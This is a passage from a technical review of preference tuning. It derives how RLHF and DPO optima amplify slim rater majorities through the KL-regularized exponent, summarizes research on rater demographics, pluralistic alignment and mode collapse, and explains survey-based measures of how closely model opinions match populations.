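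Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If M's supporters falsely report that they prefer L to C, the Borda scores become 1.10 for M, 1.00 for L and 0.90 for C, so M wins.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real datasets do not meet these conditions, and the choice of pairs can decide the winner. If raters never see L, M beats C by 55 to 45, so adding an answer that is nobody's first choice changes the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect more data. The Borda result is more useful for explaining how pooling works than for predicting which answer a particular reward model will prefer.

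#### Strength of preference

Comparisons also don't record how strongly each rater prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from users who mostly come from high-income families. Users from these families prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users each lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant and the other 20% each gain 10. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but answers that mention the grant lose 80% of their comparisons with answers that leave it out.

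The team proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. They do not conclude that strong preferences should always count for more, because a small group with extreme views could then determine the outcome.

### The case against a single reward

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that one reward model cannot represent groups with different preferences. Training on pooled data fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. If 90% of a large group and 10% of a small group prefer one answer to another, and the large group supplies 80% of the data, the pooled figure is 74%, which is 16 percentage points below the large group's figure and 64 above the small group's.

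Their first result puts a lower limit on the mismatch between the pooled reward and the reward that would suit group $u$:

$$\lVert \phi^{*} - \phi_u \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\phi^{*}$ and $\phi_u$ are the parameters of the pooled reward and the group's own reward, and $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data. $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. It is the distance between the group's preferences and those of some other group, minus the distance from that other group to the next most distant one. $D$ limits the size of the features that describe each answer. The mismatch must be larger for groups that are more distinctive or supply less data. A second result shows that a language model trained on the pooled reward will then serve the group less well, by the group's own standard, than a model trained for that group alone.

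The proof assumes unlimited data, choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. It also assumes that one group has more distinctive preferences than any other. The researchers call this group the minority, regardless of its size.

The argument is strongest for defaults. A reward model receives the prompt as well as the answer, so it can favour different answers for users who describe themselves differently. When two groups ask the same question in the same words, it has no information to distinguish them. The result shows that the pooled reward cannot match what the smaller group wants, but not that the group's view disappears.

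To test the effect of group size, the team had GPT-4 simulate raters from two groups with different preferences. They varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and checked how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

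Random guessing would be right half of the time. Most of the drop came between the first two rows, so the minority did not have to be tiny for the reward model to stop predicting its choices. Language models trained on these rewards showed a similar pattern across three such pairs of groups. Judged by the minority's standard, the tuned model beat the untuned one 52% to 54% of the time with equal groups, and 45% to 46% at 10:1. But simulated raters follow their instructions much more consistently than people do, and the researchers chose the groups to differ. The experiment shows how pooling affects a sharp disagreement, but it did not measure how common such disagreements are.

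### Who the raters are

Early accounts of preference tuning describe small groups of raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) surveyed 21 of its labellers, who came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. Ouyang and colleagues received 19 responses to a similar survey of InstructGPT's contractors. Of those who responded, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nearly 90% had a degree, and none was 65 or older. These surveys are old, and the raters for current models may be very different.

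OpenAI had also selected its contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers about which answers were better and which text was sensitive. The contractors nonetheless agreed with one another slightly less often (73% of the time) than a separate group of labellers who had not taken the screening test (77%). A reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training data almost as well as those of contractors in it, with accuracies of 70% and 72%. Both comparisons used workers from the same suppliers, so they could not show how well the reward model would represent a wider public.

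#### The PRISM dataset

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Participants chose their own topics, and the instructions encouraged them to discuss values or controversial issues. They rated opening answers from up to four models on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". An anonymous identifier links each rating to the participant's profile, so researchers can study information about raters that most preference datasets leave out.

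The best model depended on who was rating. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, while a Llama model of similar size ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because rankings also varied a good deal between random samples of 100 people.

The researchers then simulated letting different groups of Americans choose one model for everyone. A model chosen by 100 men tended to suit the population less well than one chosen by 100 people from a representative sample. When 100 White participants chose, average satisfaction across the population rose slightly but non-White participants were worse off, so a higher average can hide a loss for a minority. No choice of model satisfied most people. Even the most popular model was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three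 others, compared with 25% by chance.

PRISM's participants are more varied than OpenAI's contractors, but they are all English speakers recruited through an online work platform. The sample still leans White, Western and educated.

### Rater groups and rating design

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether differences between raters carry over into trained models. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

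Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, which normally estimates odds, so they probably do not mean that men's toxicity scores were 18% lower.

The team next used DPO to tune seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. GPT-4o mini scored the results.

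| Feedback compared | Quality | Difference in model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

These differences are about three to five percentage points and are unlikely to be due to chance. They show that a model can learn the differences between groups of raters, but they don't show which group's model is better. The study found that people disagree about what counts as emotionally aware, yet it used a single AI judge to score every model. Black raters might have preferred the model trained on Black raters' feedback. The judge agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but those experts may not have represented the groups either.

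Ratings also varied widely within each group. Agreement about toxicity among raters from the same group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1. One proposed remedy is to train a separate reward model for each group, but each model would still combine ratings from many people who disagree.

#### Ways of combining the ratings

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues kept the raters the same and varied the method for combining their ratings of each answer. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untuned models.

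| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that preserving it makes models safer, but the table supports a narrower claim. Averaging removes disagreement but worked about as well as keeping every rating, so the gain over a majority vote may come from using the raters' full range of scores. Requiring full agreement probably worked poorly because raters agreed completely on only about 15% of answers, which left too little data. In a related test, five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22% more than two-point ratings, although the two-point version also discarded every neutral rating. None of these tests measured whether the tuned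 models expressed minority views more often.

### Noise and lasting disagreement

Pooling is appropriate when raters disagree out of carelessness or indecision. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and that much of this variation is thought to be random. When disagreement is random, giving extra weight to the majority can cancel individual mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training ranks answers by their average value if raters' errors are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. This condition fails when some answers are harder to judge than others, or when one group consistently dislikes an answer that another group likes.

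The rate of disagreement cannot show which case applies. The table returns to the 60 to 40 split.

| | Two groups with firm views | Everyone unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for the first answer | 60% | 60% |
| Fitted score gap | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Two different people agree | 52% | 52% |
| One person repeats the same choice | 100% | 52% |

Only the last row differs, so the most direct test is to ask everyone twice, preferably after they have forgotten their first choice. Murthy and colleagues used this test on simulated people. Many datasets don't even let us compare different people's choices. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had only one contractor label each of most of their comparisons, to save money.

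PRISM contains some prompts that several participants happened to ask, including "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found that preferences differed even when the prompt was the same. Differences in topic therefore cannot explain all of the disagreement, but noise still could.

Researchers can also test whether a group's choices are predictable, which random errors would not be. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose reward model on PRISM participants from seven countries. The model predicted 64% of choices by South Africans but only 52% of those by Mexicans, barely better than guessing. After further training on other Mexican participants' choices, its accuracy for Mexico rose to 61%, so the original errors were not all random. The same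 procedure lowered accuracy for South Africa from 64% to 62%. The gain for Mexico may partly come from training on PRISM's style of conversation. Training on another country's participants and testing on Mexicans would help separate that effect from national preferences.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) looked for the same kind of regularity inside language models. They grouped PRISM participants by location and age, then compared a model's internal activity when it processed preferred and rejected answers. In base models, the patterns for the two kinds of answer were distinguishable, but in the tuned versions the difference was much smaller or absent. On standard preference datasets, however, tuning usually made the difference larger. The researchers suggest that tuned models are poor judges for people whose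 preferences differ from those in the tuning data. The result is only indirect evidence of lasting disagreement, because the patterns in the base models could reflect qualities that all the groups like.

Another method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues used it to estimate how much of the variation in scores depended on the answers themselves. With one version of the method, the share was 89% for the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% when they combined the two. The method detected a conflict without data on which instructions each rater had followed. But they count random error as part of hidden context, so a low share alone does not show whether raters were careless or held different views.

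A developer who treats every disagreement as a difference in values will train models on raters' mistakes. Oh and colleagues' training method carries the opposite risk, of treating differences in values as mistakes. They give less weight to a choice the more strongly it conflicts with the general reward model's scores, partly because a large conflict is more likely to be an error. The same rule would discount a community's most distinctive preferences.

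## How optimisation enlarges small preferences

A reward model that has learned a 55 to 45 split in preferences scores the favoured answer only 0.2 points higher than the other. Optimising a language model against that score can make it give the favoured answer nearly every time. The size of the effect can be derived from the RLHF objective with a little algebra.

### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

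$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The bracket contains an answer's score minus its part of the KL penalty, which grows as the model makes the answer more likely than the reference model did. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so the bracket must have the same value for every answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this condition by differentiating with respect to each $\pi(y)$, using a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities adding up to one:

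$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\log\pi(y)$ gives $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the earlier formula, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the first version of their 2026 paper, reach the same solution by rearranging the objective:

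$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^{*}$ is the only optimal model. RLHF therefore amounts to moving a model towards a fixed target distribution. How diverse that target is does not depend on whether training reaches it.

For two answers, the constant $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

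If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$, the Bradley-Terry formula sets the gap in scores to $\log(p/(1-p))$. Substituting this gap gives the two-answer result of Slocum and colleagues:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The raters' odds are raised to the power $1/\beta$, which is 10 when β is 0.1 and 100 when it is 0.01.

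### What becomes of a majority

The table shows how often the best possible model would give the answer that the majority prefers, assuming the reference model gives both answers equally often.

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.9999% |
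| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 0.1, tuning raises the odds of the majority's answer to the tenth power. A 55% majority has odds of 11 to 9, which become about 7.4 to 1. The model then gives the majority's answer about 7.4 times for every time it gives the other. For an 80% majority, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to about a million to 1.

The column for β = 1 matches the raters' preferences only because Bradley-Terry scores are measured in log-odds. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who rescales the scores before training also changes the strength of the optimisation. β alone is therefore a poor guide to how much two training runs should narrow their models.

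The exponent also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. In the earlier voting example, 55% of raters preferred a higher minimum wage to tax credits, but pooling gave tax credits a lead of 0.53 points. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, that lead becomes odds of about 200 to 1, so the best model would recommend tax credits more than 99% of the time, against the majority's preference.

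### Ties and near-ties

When two answers have the same score, the exponential term is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this holds at every value of β. The formula therefore doesn't predict collapse among exact ties, but it doesn't correct an existing imbalance either. If the reference model gives one of two correct answers 15 times as often as the other, so does the optimum, and the rarer answer would still make up only about 6% of the output after training had removed all the wrong answers.

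Exact ties are common when a program marks answers right or wrong, but rare when a reward model outputs a continuous score. Even a lead of 0.1 points makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to a rival at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. A 0.1-point error in the reward model has the same effect as a real preference of that size.

Slocum and colleagues argue from their result that even when a writer has no strong preference between two synonyms, the best RLHF model would choose one of them nearly all the time. That depends on how weak the preference is. If preferences are evenly split, the ratio between the two words stays the same as in the reference model. A 51% preference gives the favoured word a 60% share at β = 0.1. Such a slight preference comes close to eliminating the other word only near the bottom of the usual range of β.

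### Which part of the formula to blame

Three groups of researchers have explained the loss of diversity from this same solution, and they single out different parts of it.

#### The reference model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, focus on the reference model's probabilities. Even when β = 1 and the reward scores represent the raters perfectly, tuning multiplies the raters' preferences by those of the reference model. The result matches the raters' preferences only if the reference model starts out evenly split. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences.

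For example, suppose raters' choices follow the proportions in the survey on income inequality, so that they prefer the minimum wage to job training by 55 to 20, and so on.

| Answer | Even reference, β = 1 | Reference matches survey, β = 1 | Reference matches survey, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher minimum wage | 55% | 81% | 99.998% |
| Education and job training | 20% | 11% | 0.001% |
| Universal basic income | 15% | 6% | under 0.001% |
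| Lower taxes on the wealthy | 10% | 3% | under 0.001% |

In the middle column, the reference model already represents the population exactly, and so does the reward model. Combining them counts the majority twice.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for lopsided reference models in practice. They sampled pairs of answers from versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that one answer often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. The researchers suspect that differences in length are responsible, since longer texts are less probable.

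If so, the measurement shows little about views. A view can be expressed in many ways, so any one long argument for job training may be very improbable even if the model argues for job training half the time. The theoretical point still holds, but it applies to the total probability of all the texts that express a view.

#### The two halves of the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty, which sounds odd given that the penalty holds the model near a more diverse reference. Their reasoning is clearer once the divergence is split in two:

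$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the model writes text to which the reference model assigns low probability. The second, the model's own entropy, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. Subtracting the penalty therefore rewards entropy, and β sets the weight of both terms. A developer who lowers β to let the model move away from the reference also lowers the reward for variety.

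Removing the penalty would make matters worse. Xiao and colleagues show that without any penalty, the best model always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. Slocum's team objects that one number controls two things, and their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each its own weight.

Their explanation is compatible with the one from Xiao's team, since tuning multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose the reference model favours the minority's answer by 9 to 1 and 55% of raters prefer the majority's answer. That answer then gets 12% of outputs at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.1 and 86% at β = 0.05. Lowering β therefore shifts outputs from the reference model's preference towards that of the raters' majority.

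#### The relative size of rewards and penalties

GX-Chen and colleagues treat both as parts of one balance. Two answers come out equally likely when

$$r(y_2) - r(y_1) = \beta\left(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\right)$$

One test used a toy model with 100 possible outputs. One group of good outputs had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1.0 but was less likely under the reference. The equation predicts that the two groups become equally likely at a β of about 0.132, and the trained model did switch from favouring the first group to favouring the second as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. Away from such a crossover, one group soon dominates, so the optimum is diverse only if β falls in a narrow range or the rewards are adjusted.

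The team's main target is a different diagnosis. The usual penalty is the "reverse" KL divergence, which averages over the tuned model's answers, and researchers often describe it as mode-seeking, meaning that it settles on one cluster of answers. The "forward" version averages over the reference model's answers and has a reputation for covering them all. GX-Chen's team show that with a flexible enough model either version can have a diverse or a narrow optimum, depending on β, the rewards and the reference. Under the forward penalty an answer's probability is

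$$\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Tied answers again keep their reference ratio. Xiao's team likewise found that replacing the KL divergence with others from the same mathematical family does not remove the reference model's influence.

### What happens on the way to the optimum

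All these explanations concern the model that training ends up producing. In January 2026, Sinha, Elango and Liu made a different argument, about the training process, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that maximising the average reward is enough to narrow a model's range of outputs, whatever the penalty or the reward model.

They consider a model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and improves its average reward in small, exact steps. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and advantage $a_i$ (its reward minus the model's current average), then

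$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Training multiplies each outcome's advantage by its current probability. When two answers are equally good, the more probable one therefore gets a larger boost, which widens its lead and makes its next boost larger still.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20%, and a single wrong answer the remaining 50%. Under the equation, by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the split between the two correct answers has shifted from 60/40 to about 83/17. This effect weakens as mistakes disappear, because the model's average reward approaches the reward for a correct answer and the advantage of correct answers shrinks towards zero.

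Sinha and colleagues' theorem does not cover RLHF as developers usually run it, although they call collapse inevitable. They say their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation as long as the objective is still the average reward, but a KL penalty changes the objective. They also write that a penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning.

#### Chance and sampling

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studies training on checkable tasks with no KL penalty and describes the objective as indifferent to how a model divides its probability among correct answers. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that spreads its probability over a hundred, so the training process determines which kind of model results.

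Real training draws a small batch of answers to each prompt and reinforces the correct ones. A correct answer that the model gives 1% of the time appears in only about 15% of batches of 16. In the other batches, it receives no reinforcement, while any correct answers that do appear are reinforced. Lochab's team reproduced this process in a toy model with three correct outputs. The output that started with the highest probability ended up with most of the probability. When all three started equal, chance differences in the first batches were enough to determine which one became dominant.

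Lochab's and Sinha's teams disagree about whether the objective is neutral or is itself the cause, but they propose nearly the same mechanism, in which common answers receive larger updates. Both accounts conflict more sharply with the formula for the optimum than with each other, and that conflict is over tied answers.

| Account | Tied answers, one commoner at the start | Tied answers, equally common at the start |
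|---|---|---|
| Optimum with a KL penalty | Keep their ratio | Stay equal |
| Exact updates without a penalty | The commoner one pulls ahead | Stay equal, but the balance is unstable |
| Sampled updates without a penalty | The commoner one usually wins | One wins by chance |

To test their remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several KL weights between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a model that gave only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula could explain those runs if the starting model favoured 1 very strongly. But it can't explain a run that settled on 2, because the optimum never changes which of two equally rewarded answers is more likely. Something in the training process must have overridden the penalty in the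 runs that settled on 2.

Sinha's team found a larger effect in a small grid world they built. Two end points carried the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. Under ordinary training, the policy reached both end points early on but then almost entirely stopped reaching the one with 7 paths, despite an entropy bonus.

#### Losing the best answer

The path training takes can also eliminate answers that the optimum would favour. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20%, a slightly worse one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60%, and the rest have a reward of 0. The model's average reward is 0.74. In the equation from Sinha's team, the best answer gets a boost of 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 and the second-best gets 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096, so the second-best answer's lead in probability grows even though its reward is lower.

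*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) proves that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind the standard RLHF methods, can drive the probability of the best answer close to zero while the average reward keeps rising, even when the starting model gives that answer at least one time in six. Recovery can then take exponentially many steps. The proof assumes exact updates, so the drop is not caused by chance in sampling.

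A KL penalty does not prevent this. The penalty has to be weak to allow a nearly optimal reward, and in the constructed case a weak penalty pulls the model back strongly only after the probability of the best answer has fallen close to zero. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how often ordinary prompts resemble them. Huang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in practice because their example is so simple.

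### DPO's route to the same target

DPO skips the reward model but inherits the exponent. Suppose many people have judged the same pair and a share $p$ of them preferred $y_1$. Let $g$ be the gap inside the DPO loss, which is β times the change in the log-odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ since the reference model. The average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-g)$$

and it is smallest when $\sigma(g) = p$. Solving for the model's odds gives the reference odds times $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$, as in RLHF. A 60% majority at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 58 under either method.

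Preference datasets rarely contain many judgements of the same pair. With a single judgement, 100% of the recorded preferences favour the chosen answer, and no finite gap minimises the loss. Training can always reduce the loss further by making the rejected answer less likely. In practice, the gap stays finite because training ends after a limited number of steps and similar pairs with opposite labels push the model in opposite directions. A reward model fitted to single judgements has the same problem, but RLHF then trains the language model on the reward model's finite scores with a KL penalty, a second stage that DPO lacks.

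β still matters when training stops early. The loss's pull on the gap drops to about a tenth of its starting strength once $g$ reaches 3. To reach that point, the model must shift the log-odds by 30 at β = 0.1 and by 300 at β = 0.01, so a smaller β allows a much larger change before the pull weakens.

DPO can also shift probability to answers outside its dataset. RLHF can correct this if its reward model gives those answers low scores. Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which DPO performed worse than RLHF, and one proposed reason is that DPO's fixed set of pairs doesn't match what the model writes later. The two methods can therefore lose different kinds of diversity even when they share a target, a dataset and a value of β.

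### Does real training follow the formula?

The closest match comes from an experiment by Dierking and colleagues that removed most of the practical difficulties. They used multiple-choice questions to train models towards one side of disagreements about cultural values. Because only a few answers were permitted, they could calculate the average reward and the KL penalty in their RLHF runs exactly, without sampling. With more training, the model's ordinary answers favoured the chosen side more strongly. After the same number of steps, models trained with a weaker penalty were also harder to steer towards the other side, both in RLHF runs with Llama 3.1 and in DPO runs with GPT-4.1 mini.

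That supports the predicted role of β, but it is less informative about slim majorities because the training labels in the standard runs all favoured one side.

The formula fits free text less well. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward model, using two common algorithms. The table compares the resulting models with the starting model.

| Model | Average reward in training | N-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
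|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.9 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| After GRPO | 14.8 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| After RLOO | 15.6 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |

At β = 0.1, if two answers start out equally likely, the optimal policy makes the one with a one-point higher reward about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Yet embedding diversity fell by only about an eighth, and the number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed, presumably because training stopped far from the optimum.

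The KL penalty also protects some kinds of variety more than others. If the reference model gives each of 100 tokens in a story a probability of 50%, a model that always writes that exact story has a KL divergence of 69, which reduces its reward by 6.9 points at β = 0.1. A model that always takes one side of an evenly divided question, but varies its wording, loses only 0.07 points. A slight preference in the reward model can easily outweigh the second penalty but rarely the first. In theory, RLHF could remove a point of view while leaving vocabulary and sentence structure almost as varied as before.

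Kirk and colleagues found that their summarisation models became less varied as the KL penalty grew, and this is the result that fits worst. The theorem from Huang's team can't explain it, because its mechanism only works when the penalty is weak. A possible explanation is that runs with different values of β may have stopped at different distances from their optima.

The software may also not apply the penalty as written. A KL divergence over every possible text can't be computed exactly, so training programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two common estimators, each used in two ways: subtracted from the reward, or added to the loss. Both estimate the size of the divergence correctly on average, but of the four combinations, only subtracting the simple log-ratio from the reward also pushes the model in the right direction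 on average. Adding the same log-ratio to the loss exerts no push on average, so the model would have no consistent pull towards the reference whether β was 0.05 or 1.

Shah and colleagues confirmed that the choice affects training. Some runs on mathematics problems became unstable when the log-ratio was in the loss, and training broke down when the other estimator was subtracted from the reward. The combination that GRPO made popular was stable but still biased. The study measured accuracy rather than diversity, and standard RLHF subtracts its penalty from the reward, so a faulty estimator may not have affected Kirk's runs. The findings are a stronger reason for caution about newer models trained with GRPO, where a published β may not describe the penalty the model received.

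## How a model's views are compared with those of populations

Preference tuning can turn a slight preference among raters into an answer the model gives almost every time, which changes which populations its answers appear to match. Researchers usually measure this match with opinion surveys, because representative samples of people in many countries have already answered the questions.

### From a survey question to a similarity score

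Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA, which several later studies reuse. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question it gives the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. The comparison has three steps:

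1. Give the model the question and its lettered options, and read the probability of each letter as the next token. Rescale these probabilities so that they add up to one.
2. Measure how similar this distribution is to a country's answers.
3. Average the similarity over all the questions.

The second step often uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the one halfway between them:

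$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $P$ is the model's distribution and $Q$ is the country's. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they share no answers. The similarity is 1 minus the divergence.

Suppose country A splits 60/40 between two options and country B splits 40/60. A base model splits 50/50, and its tuned version splits 95/5. The halfway distribution between the tuned model and country A is 77.5/22.5. The KL divergence from it is 0.171 for the model and 0.110 for the country. The similarity is 1 minus the average of these, 0.141, which gives 0.86.

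| Model | 1 − divergence, with A | 1 − divergence, with B | 1 − distance, with A | 1 − distance, with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (50/50) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Tuned (95/5) | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The tuned model is less similar to both countries than the base model was, and it is now more similar to A than to B by 0.14. Tuning could produce this result without any data from A. At β = 0.1, if about 57% of raters prefer one option, that is enough to move an evenly split model to roughly 95/5, and those raters are less one-sided than country A. If the same small majority had preferred the other option, the tuned model would have been more similar to B.

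The two right-hand columns use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Durmus and colleagues used the distance, while *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) used the divergence on questions from the same dataset, so their scores are not comparable. Ryan's team also kept only the 245 questions that all seven of their chosen countries had answered. Pew asked most of its questions in only a few countries, so without this filter each country's average would be based on different questions.

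Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and then further trained on written principles. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They could also be far more one-sided than the answers of the people surveyed. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

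### Other measures

#### Distance between ordered answers

Jensen-Shannon similarity ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0, and so does one that always answers "not at all". Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, therefore used the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability along the scale:

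$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\big|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\big|, \qquad \text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W(P,Q)}{N-1}$$

$N$ is the number of options, and $F_P(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or below. On a four-point scale, the "fair amount" model now scores 0.67 and the "not at all" model still scores 0.

This measure can overrate models that choose the middle option. If half of a population chooses 1 on a five-point scale and half chooses 5, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.5, the same as one that always answers 1. With Jensen-Shannon similarity, the first model would score 0 and the second 0.69.

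Santurkar's team compared nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew surveys of Americans with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They also calculated the alignment between pairs of human groups as a reference for the models' scores. Most models matched the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

#### Position on a cultural map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed models on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Its two axes, traditional to secular values and survival to self-expression values, are the ones that Zhang, Milli and colleagues used. The map is based on ten survey questions, on subjects such as happiness, trust, religion and abortion. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the two weighted combinations of answers that capture the most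 variation among respondents. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, write the calculation for a model as

$$s = W_{\mathrm{rot}}\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

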